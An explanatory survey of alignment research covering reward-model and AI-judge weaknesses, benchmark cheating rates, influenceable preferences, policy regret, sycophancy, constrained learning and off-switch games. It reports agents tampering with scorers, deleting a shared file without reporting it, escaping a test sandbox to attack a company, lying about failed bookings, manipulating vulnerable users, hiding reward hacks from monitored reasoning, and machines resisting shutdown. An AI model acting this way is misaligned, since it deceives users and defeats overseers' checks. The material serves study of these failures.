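Anisha Gunjal and colleagues reported in 2025 that training with rubrics improved scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by up to about 30% compared with training on a single overall grade from an AI judge. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the result shows that the method helps a model meet written criteria. It is weaker evidence that the advice improved in ways the criteria left out. For example, if a rubric gives points for mentioning warning signs, a response can earn them by listing the signs of many unrelated diseases, which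 would not help a worried patient.

An AI judge can also apply a constitution, a set of general written principles. In the method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI model compares two responses according to one of the principles, and a reward model is trained on these comparisons. The principles are much broader than a rubric, so the loss depends more on how the judge interprets them. Two judges that interpret "choose the less harmful response" differently produce different losses from the same text.

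AI judgments can work as well as human ones on some tasks. In a 2023 experiment at Google, Harrison Lee and colleagues trained a dialogue model on comparisons made by an AI model that followed short written instructions. Human raters considered 88% of the dialogue model's responses harmless, compared with 76% after training on human comparisons and 64% before either kind of training.

Judges also have weaknesses that a deliberate search can find. In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues constructed a text unrelated to the questions in AlpacaEval 2.0 and submitted it as the answer to every one. The benchmark's judge, a version of GPT-4, gave it a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%. They designed the text to fool the judge, so this is not a typical result of training. But it shows how large the judge's error can be on a single answer, even though its rankings of ordinary models agree fairly well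 with people's.

### How often agents cheat

By 2026, several organisations were measuring how often agents exploit the tests they are given. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same tests, the share of runs in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

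In December, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Agents carry out ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and the company records how often they cheat. It counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

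| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The small differences near the top mean little, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences show that capable models need not cheat often. Each rate depends on the tasks and on what the testers count as a cheat, so none of them is a general probability of cheating.

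A low rate of cheating can also matter a lot when there are many agents or when a single cheat does serious harm. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

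### Penalising the discussion of shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning often mentions a shortcut before the model takes it. A developer might therefore try to reduce cheating by penalising such mentions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which the training signal was applied to the written reasoning, so a model could avoid a penalty by leaving the shortcut out.

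*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during the run. But features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

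This was one small run, and the model was not part of any product. But the comparison makes it likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. Developers who leave the reasoning alone can still read it to find shortcuts their tests miss.

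## When the learner changes the people who judge it

A unit test judges a program the same way however often the program runs, but people who rate a chatbot may judge it differently after months of using it. Their ratings can change for three reasons:

- **Drift.** Preferences change by themselves, as when somebody stops liking sweet food. Hedge's regret bound still holds, because it lets losses change arbitrarily, but the best single option in hindsight may not suit what the person wants now.
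- **Distorted judgement.** The person wants the same thing as before, but the learner has misled them about whether they are getting it. A customer may give a good rating to a chatbot that falsely reports a successful booking. The intended objective stays the same, and the stand-in's error e grows.
- **Changed preferences.** The learner alters what the person wants. There is then one intended objective from before the change and another from after it, and e can be small for one and large for the other.

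### A reward function that can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a variable θ to the usual model of reinforcement learning to represent the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change both θ and the state of the world s. Each θ has its own reward function, which scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different state of mind. The model can therefore represent what someone thinks today about being manipulated tomorrow, even if they would be happy about it then.

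In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| Bob's state of mind | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system maximises the sum of the scores he gives at each step. Over n steps, always showing him conspiracy theories gives a total of −100 + 100(n − 1), and doing nothing gives 10n. Over two steps, doing nothing has the higher total, 20 against 0. Over three, showing the theories has the higher total, 100 against 30, although Bob in his natural state would have scored that plan −300.

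Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise:

| Definition | Whose scores count | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Influence him, if there are at least three steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Influence him, even with one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
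| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Do nothing, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Do nothing | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still permit influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, if preferences evolve as they would have without the AI | Do nothing | Forbids even welcome influence |
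| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Do nothing, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Permits quick manipulation and prevents planning |
| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen state of mind | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind the person could reach | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Under ParetoUD, a policy qualifies only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. The system then picks a qualifying policy that it can't improve as judged from one state of mind without making it worse as judged from another.

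Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to real-time reward. Standard RLHF comes closest to final reward, because people judge a response after it has affected them.

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can still reward changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, but the system keeps pushing him to continue. Natural-shifts and myopic reward give the same result.

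Shortening the planning horizon protects Bob but does not work in general. Clickbait raises reward within a single step, while users lose trust in the recommendations only over a longer horizon. But lengthening the horizon can also encourage influence. For a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of mind, Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward favours influence over a long enough horizon if the average reward after the change is higher than any available without it.

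### Objections to the model

Carroll and colleagues argue that treating θ as part of the state and using a single ordinary reward function either amounts to choosing real-time reward or leaves open which θ to use for scoring.

Another objection is that the numbers must be wrong, because Bob would have scored the conspiracy theories far below −100 if he really minded them. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep giving more extreme scores without limit. Adding their scores also requires a common scale for a person's earlier and later selves, much as adding utilities requires one for different people.

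Appealing to the person's "true" preferences does not help much either, because the learner would have to separate those preferences from the person's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't do this from behaviour alone.

The most serious difficulty comes from a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would leave Bob alone but might nudge Diana. A rule that uses only the scores and the effects of actions has to treat the two cases alike, so more data about the scores can't determine which influence is acceptable.

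It seems fair to object that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two stories, such as whether the influence was honest and whether the person would have agreed to it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a change from one state of mind to another. A richer model could include such scores, but someone would still have to decide which self's scores should count. Several of the definitions also need a baseline of "doing nothing", which is hard to define for a recommender system that has to show something.

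### Policy regret

Ordinary regret compares the learner's choices with alternatives under the same sequence of losses, even if the learner's own earlier choices produced those losses. Suppose a reviewer scores one answer in each of 1,000 rounds. She gives good answers a score of 1 if nobody has flattered her. A learner flatters her in round one and gets a score of 1, but she then gives every later answer 0.5, however good it is.

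| | Total score |
|---|---|
| The learner, which flatters once and then gives good answers | 500.5 |
| Good answers throughout, scored by the reviewer as the learner left her | 500.5 |
| Good answers throughout, with a reviewer nobody has flattered | 1,000 |

Ordinary regret compares the first two rows and is 0. Policy regret, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define, compares the first row with the third and is 499.5, or about T/2. Let xₜ be the learner's choice in round t, and let the loss ℓₜ depend on all choices so far. For a fixed alternative y, the two comparisons are

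ordinary: E Σ [ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)],

policy: E Σ [ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − ℓₜ(y, …, y)],

and the regret is the value for the y that makes it largest. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can achieve low ordinary regret just by making the alternatives look bad.

If the losses can depend on everything the learner has ever done, no learner can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than T. Suppose the learner's first choice is option y with probability p above 0. From round two onwards, let the loss be 1 if the first choice was y and 0 otherwise, whatever the learner does later. The learner's expected loss is then p(T − 1), while always choosing any other option would give a loss of 0. With two options, p is at least 1/2 for one of them. Ordinary regret is 0 because all the options have the same loss after round one.

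A guarantee is possible if the loss depends only on the current choice and the previous m. Arora and colleagues' method repeats each choice for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m, and gives an ordinary bandit algorithm only the average loss of the batch. If that algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, then

policy regret ≤ τ R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's own regret, with each batch counted as one round. The second covers the first m rounds of each batch, when earlier choices still affect the losses, and the third covers an unfinished batch at the end. For EXP3 with k options, a suitable τ gives a bound of about

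(m + 1)(7k ln k)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With 10 options, a million rounds and m = 1, this is about 109,000, compared with 6,800 for EXP3's ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues left open whether a better rate was possible, and in 2014 Ofer Dekel and colleagues proved that T^(2/3) is the best possible for bandits, apart from logarithmic factors, even with m = 1. These bounds assume that flattery's effect on a reviewer soon wears off, so they don't cover permanent changes.

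*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, which it does not always do. Suppose a reviewer who got an honest answer last time scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 1, while a reviewer who was flattered last time scores them 0.2 and 0.4. Flattery always scores 0.2 more in the current round, so a learner with low ordinary regret has to flatter nearly every time. It then averages about 0.4, whereas constant honesty would have averaged 0.8.

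Policy regret accounts for how people respond, but not for whether the response is good. If we count Bob's scores as he gives them, a system that leaves him alone for 1,000 steps earns 10,000, and one that converts him to conspiracy theories earns 99,800. Leaving him alone therefore has a policy regret of 89,800. Its ordinary regret is 0, because the unconverted Bob dislikes conspiracy theories in every round.

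### When forecasts change the data

Forecasts can also change what they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) write D(h) for the distribution of cases that results from using the rule h. The performative risk of h is its expected loss on D(h). A rule h is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, and performatively stable if no other rule has a lower expected loss on D(h).

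One example is a bank that charges risky borrowers more, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose half of all applicants have a warning sign, and 70% of these would default if the bank forecast 50% for everyone. Each 10 points added to the forecast raises their default rate by 2 points. The other applicants have a 30% default rate at the same 50% forecast, and each 10 points taken off the forecast lowers it by 2 points. The bank minimises squared error and repeatedly retrains on the latest data. After starting at 50% for everyone, it forecasts 70% for applicants with the sign, and 74% of them default. It then forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, both the forecast and the default rate approach 75%.

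| | Forecast with the sign | Actual default rate with the sign | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rule | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal rule | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

In Perdomo and colleagues' general version, the stable forecast differs from 50% by μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one by μ/(1 − 2ε). Here μ, the original difference, and ε, the strength of the feedback, are both 0.2. The optimal rule exaggerates the difference because this pushes default rates towards 0% or 100%, where outcomes are easier to predict. It minimizes the bank's prediction loss but causes more defaults among the applicants with the sign.

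A stable rule has no regret if we hold its data fixed, just as ordinary regret holds the losses fixed. The optimal rule accounts for how the data change in response to it, as policy regret does. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given rule produces the same data whenever the bank uses it. This assumption rules out the permanent damage from a first choice that made low policy regret impossible.

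Retraining does not always converge. If the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the rule. A strongly convex loss curves upwards at least as much as some parabola. They also prove that stable and optimal rules are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data, ε bounds how fast the data change with the rule, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature.

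In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) argue that a stable rule can be far from optimal, and give conditions under which a learner can minimise performative risk directly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the stable rule as a good approximation under certain assumptions. These claims are compatible because the bound on how far the stable rule can be from the optimal one is small only when feedback is weak.

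### Sycophancy and the training signal

A language model is sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can increase sycophancy. As in the derivation of DPO, the best model under the KL penalty reweights each of the reference model's responses by exp(r/β). Suppose a user states a false belief, the reference model agrees 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 1 point higher than correction. Training then raises agreement to 40% if β = 1 and to 93% if β = 0.25.

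Agreement with a false belief rises exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap by having public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

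They also derive the smallest change that prevents the increase, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses. In the example, the penalty is 1, equal to the gap. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and training might exploit the detector's mistakes. They have not yet tested whether this correction preserves more of the benefits of training than cruder corrections do.

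A model trained on user feedback can also learn which users are easy to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. The model learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else.

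Williams and colleagues' remedies worked only partly. Using safety examples for up to 75% of the training data barely changed the harmful behaviour, but improved scores on standard safety tests. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what behaviour training can produce if such users exist, not how common they are.

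In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

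OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. It does show that a test based on user ratings can miss sycophancy, because sycophancy raises those ratings.

### Measured effects on people

Experiments confirm that people reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. This could mean that short-term ratings are a poor guide to people's interests, or that some people want to defer to an AI.

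Those results concern what people reward. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI changes what people want. They asked people to choose a human or an AI for a conversation about an emotional experience, then assigned partners at random, regardless of their choice. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. Yet five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, whichever partner they had originally wanted. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

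People can become more willing to return to an AI without being better off. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomised trials with 3,534 people that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. Over four weeks with relationship-seeking AI, how much people wanted to continue diverged from how much they enjoyed the conversations, and the researchers found no clear benefit to psychological or social health. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that the effect in its title developed over time.

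Shi and colleagues assigned participants at random, so there is good evidence that the conversations caused the shift. It is less clear that participants' underlying preferences changed, since some may simply have learned that the AI was more helpful than they expected. A developer who trained a model to maximise repeat use would reward it for causing the shift in either case.

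## Learning with several requirements or an uncertain objective

Repeat use, thumbs up and test scores each capture only part of what people want from an AI system. A developer can instead write many separate requirements, all of which the system must meet. The developer can also build a system that starts out uncertain about its objective and therefore has a reason to ask people about it.

### Many requirements in place of one loss

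Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call their extension of PAC learning "Aligned-PAC learning". A requirement has three parts: a loss ℓ, a distribution of cases D, and a threshold τ, which is the highest acceptable expected loss. (Their own word for a requirement is "proxy".) Requirements come from a distribution Q, and the aim is to find a rule h that minimises

P[ E[ℓ(h, z)] > τ ],

where (ℓ, D, τ) is a random draw from Q and z is a random case from D. This is the probability that h violates a randomly drawn requirement.

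In their driving example, one requirement covers imitation of human drivers on ordinary roads and another covers collisions in hazardous situations. The numbers below are invented to show the difference this makes:

| | Model A | Model B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation loss on ordinary roads | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Chance of a collision in a hazard | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A has the lower average loss because hazards are rare, but it violates the hazard requirement, while B meets every requirement. Even perfect imitation on ordinary roads would not help A, because there is no benefit to lowering a loss that is already below its threshold. The weight of the hazard requirement also does not depend on how rare hazards are.

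The thresholds therefore matter a great deal. A collision rate of 1.9% counts as no worse than a rate of zero.

### Estimating the gap on unseen requirements

A model may meet the requirements it trained on and fail others of the same kind. To measure this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give each requirement a score of 0 if the expected loss is within the threshold, and otherwise the square of the excess. The misalignment gap is the average score over Q minus the average over the training requirements. A small gap is reassuring only if the average training score is also small, since a model that fails every requirement equally badly has a gap of zero.

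The simplest estimate draws N requirements from each group, tests the model on k fresh examples of each, and subtracts one average score from the other. With losses and thresholds between 0 and 1, the estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ if

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε,

both rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 examples.

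The total number of examples grows as 1/ε³ because small samples make violations look worse than they are. If the true loss is exactly at the threshold, the sample average still exceeds it about half the time by chance, and squaring those excesses gives a positive score. Scoring most requirements with only one or two examples, and estimating the correction for this bias from fewer requirements with more examples each, reduces the total. The numbers of requirements and examples then both grow as ln(1/δ)/ε².

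No method can improve on that order. A matching lower bound holds for the number of examples, and another holds for the number of fresh requirements, even if the tester is told the exact loss on each requirement. But the improved method is mainly of theoretical interest. With the constants in the proofs and δ = 0.05, it needs about 4 million examples for ε = 0.1, and it beats the simple method only when ε is below about 0.0015.

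### A certificate for passing every test

A developer may only need to know that a model seldom violates requirements by much. For this there is a cheaper procedure: draw n fresh requirements, test the model on k fresh examples of each, and accept it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. If the model violates more than a share ε of all requirements by more than a margin γ, its chance of passing is at most

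exp(−nε(1 − e^(−2kγ²))).

This is at most δ if k = ln 2/(2γ²) and n = 2 ln(1/δ)/ε, both rounded up.

To check with 95% confidence that a model violates no more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1, the developer needs 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in total. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test with 35 examples detects a violation of more than 0.1 at least half the time. If the model has such violations on more than 5% of requirements, each test has more than a 2.5% chance of detecting one, so the chance that all 120 tests miss is below 5%.

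The certificate limits how often bad models are accepted, but it often rejects good ones. Suppose each of the 120 requirements allows a failure rate of 10%, and a model passes a requirement if it fails at most 3 of 35 examples. A model with a true failure rate of 5% on every requirement meets them all, but it has about a 10% chance of failing more than 3 examples on each one, so it almost never passes all 120. A model with a true failure rate of 1% passes all 120 about 95% of the time.

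The developer must also fix the model before the test, because if 20 bad models each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A violation rate of 5% is an average over Q, so a model can pass while always violating a requirement that has 1% of the weight, even an important one.

### Training on many requirements at once

Minimising the average loss over all requirements would let success on one pay for failure on another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead use a form of boosting, which trains a series of models and puts more weight each time on what the earlier ones got wrong:

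1. Give the n training requirements equal weights.
2. Train a model to minimise the weighted average of their losses.
3. Test the model on one fresh example from each requirement. Multiply the requirement's weight by exp(η(loss − τ)), and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for B rounds. The result is an ensemble that picks one of the B models at random each time somebody uses it.

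The weights change as in Hedge, except that a high loss raises a weight instead of lowering it. If the models kept violating one requirement, its weight would grow exponentially until step 2 had to produce a model that satisfied it.

The guarantee needs two assumptions. Some single model must meet almost every requirement in Q with at least γ to spare, and step 2 must always come within ξ of the lowest possible weighted loss, where ξ is smaller than γ. Write ρ for γ − ξ, and set η = ρ/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ensemble then meets every training requirement with ρ/4 to spare after

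B = 32 ln((n + 1)/δ) / ρ²

rounds, rounded up. With 100 requirements, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, that means training 24,355 models, which is out of the question for large networks, although the bound may be pessimistic. The guarantee also covers only the ensemble's average. If the threshold for collisions is 2%, one model in 50 could collide in half of all hazards without breaking it.

### How many requirements, and whose

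The boosting theorem covers only the training requirements. The main question Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open is how many requirements a learner must see before it also does well on unseen ones. If the class of rules is finite and each expected loss can be measured exactly, the ordinary PAC argument gives a bound, with requirements in place of examples. But even in ordinary learning, such bounds are often too loose to explain how well neural networks generalise.

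*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) gives an answer to a related problem for some infinite classes. It studies substitutes for missing data on people's sensitive traits, which have to work for many prediction tasks. It bounds how many people and tasks a learner must sample for its success to carry over to new ones, using a measure of the class's complexity that equals d for weighted sums of d features.

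Every guarantee is also relative to Q, which somebody has to specify. A thousand near-copies of one requirement may leave most of the task uncovered, and the weights in Q determine which failures count most. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but they point out that the agent may share blind spots with the model it tests. Aligned-PAC therefore breaks the problem of writing a loss into smaller parts that people may find easier, but it doesn't remove the problem.

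### Constrained and Seldonian learning

Individual requirements of this form appeared earlier in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020), which considers one main loss and a list of constraints, each with its own loss and distribution. Given enough examples from every distribution, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a rule that is nearly optimal on the main loss and nearly meets each constraint. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) extends this definition to constraints that apply at individual points instead of on average. In both papers the learner sees every constraint, so the question of unseen requirements does not arise.

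Seldonian algorithms put the guarantee on the learning algorithm itself. The framework in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) requires

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where a(D) is what algorithm a returns for data D, and g is positive when the result behaves in a way the user has ruled out. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), such an algorithm returns a solution only when it has enough evidence that the constraints will hold. If the user allows at most a 5% chance of harm and wants 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 separate test cases without a single harmful one.

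The user can state such a limit directly, which is easier than guessing how heavily to penalise harm in a loss function. But the 2017 framework doesn't protect against harmful behaviour that the user never considered. Aligned-PAC can help when the overlooked requirement is in Q but missing from the training sample, though neither method helps if the requirement isn't in Q.

### Assistance games

All of these methods need people who can write requirements. In an assistance game, the person may know what they want without being able to write it down, and the machine has to find out. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a person and a machine that both receive the reward

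R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the machine, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible θ. Both try to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards.

This changes what the machine does with the reward it infers. A robot that watches somebody make coffee should conclude that the person wants coffee, rather than start wanting coffee itself. It also changes what the person should do, because acting naturally is often a poor way to teach.

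In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Paperclips are worth θ each and staples 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who maximises the value of their own items makes two staples. A robot that assumes people act this way and starts with all values of θ equally likely then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that both are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. A learner that treats every demonstration as the person's best immediate choice, as inverse reinforcement learning usually does, may therefore misread people who are trying to teach it.

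### When asking beats acting

Take an assistant that could delete a folder of old files. There is an 80% chance that the user no longer needs them, in which case deleting them is worth 10. Otherwise it is worth −20. The assistant has three options:

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete the files | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Leave them alone | 0 |
| Ask, and delete them only if the user agrees | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

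Asking is worth 4 more than acting, so the assistant should ask unless the question's burden on the user is greater than 4. If the chance that the user doesn't need the files were 99%, asking would add only 0.2, so with a burden of 1 per question the assistant should go ahead without asking.

For an action with unknown value U, the benefit of asking a person who always answers correctly is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

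This is never negative, and is positive if U could be either above or below zero. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same calculation to a robot that can disable its own off switch. Leaving the switch alone amounts to asking, because the person can stop a harmful action. A robot uncertain about the person's wishes therefore has a reason to keep the switch working.

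Asking is less useful when people make mistakes. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability q, asking about the files is worth 8 − 12q, which is less than acting once q exceeds one third. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are only partly rational, a machine defers to them only if it is uncertain about what they want. But more uncertainty is not always better, because a machine that knows almost nothing about what people want can't work out which actions are worth proposing.

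### A written reward as evidence

A designer who has written a reward can still leave the machine uncertain about it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that the probability of writing a reward w′ when the intended reward is w is proportional to

exp(β V(w′; w)),

where V(w′; w) is the value, under w, of the behaviour that w′ produces in the environments the designer had in mind. A larger β means a more careful designer. Intended rewards that would judge all behaviour in those environments alike fit the written reward equally well, even if they disagree everywhere else.

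"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and who never thinks of lava. Her test maps contain none, so her reward gives no evidence about whether lava is good or bad. Suppose the robot's prior makes lava equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, and a shortcut across it saves time worth 2. The average value of crossing is 2, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses, just as it would if it took Alice's reward literally. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward goes round and gets 0. A robot that can ask Alice crosses only if lava is good, and gets 0.5 × 102 = 51 on average.

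Uncertainty therefore changes what a machine does only if the machine is also cautious or able to learn more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning on simulated maps, and their robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward. It did less well when it saw only the output of a classifier that had never been trained on lava. They acknowledge that caution also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer questions will be a better solution.

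*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) applies this idea to several rewards, one written for each environment. The designer doesn't have to worry whether a reward works in the other environments, because the method treats them all as evidence about a single intended reward. This made the designers' job easier and led to better performance.

### When the prior is wrong

All these benefits depend on the machine's prior. If the assistant is certain that nobody needs old files, it gains nothing by asking, so it deletes them. Updating on evidence can't correct a prior that gives the truth a probability of zero.

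*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake reverses a sign, so the machine evaluates the −50 as 54. The faulty machine then takes the risky action whatever the human says. In 5% of all cases, the machine is faulty and the risky action is really worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected result is negative even if the human gives perfect instructions. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty machine ignores that too.

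*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) similarly argues that a robot whose list of possible preferences is incomplete becomes overconfident and obeys less than it should. An incorrect model of how people behave can have the same effect.

One reply is to build the machine to obey shutdown instructions. In Carey's example this raises the expected result to 0.9, because the human can ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it does something else. But the problem returns if the machine can reach its goal by a route where nobody can shut it down. Another proposal is to have the machine obey at first and check whether its model predicts the human's orders, but this catches only mistakes that show up early.

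Designers can also make the prior broader. Carey objects that no computer can reason about every possible objective, so designers will have to use approximations, which may contain errors. This seems right, but it is not an argument for a fixed objective, which amounts to a prior that puts all its weight on a single reward. A broad prior fails in fewer cases, though it can't guarantee that a faulty machine will accept correction. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together ensure that a machine in an assistance game follows shutdown requests. Two of them are that the human never asks for a shutdown without need and that the machine knows everything the human has observed.

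### Tests with people and simulated users

Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan for every objective the person might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact method that takes exponentially less computation than earlier ones and, unlike them, doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational. Even so, most experiments involved about ten possible objectives or fewer.

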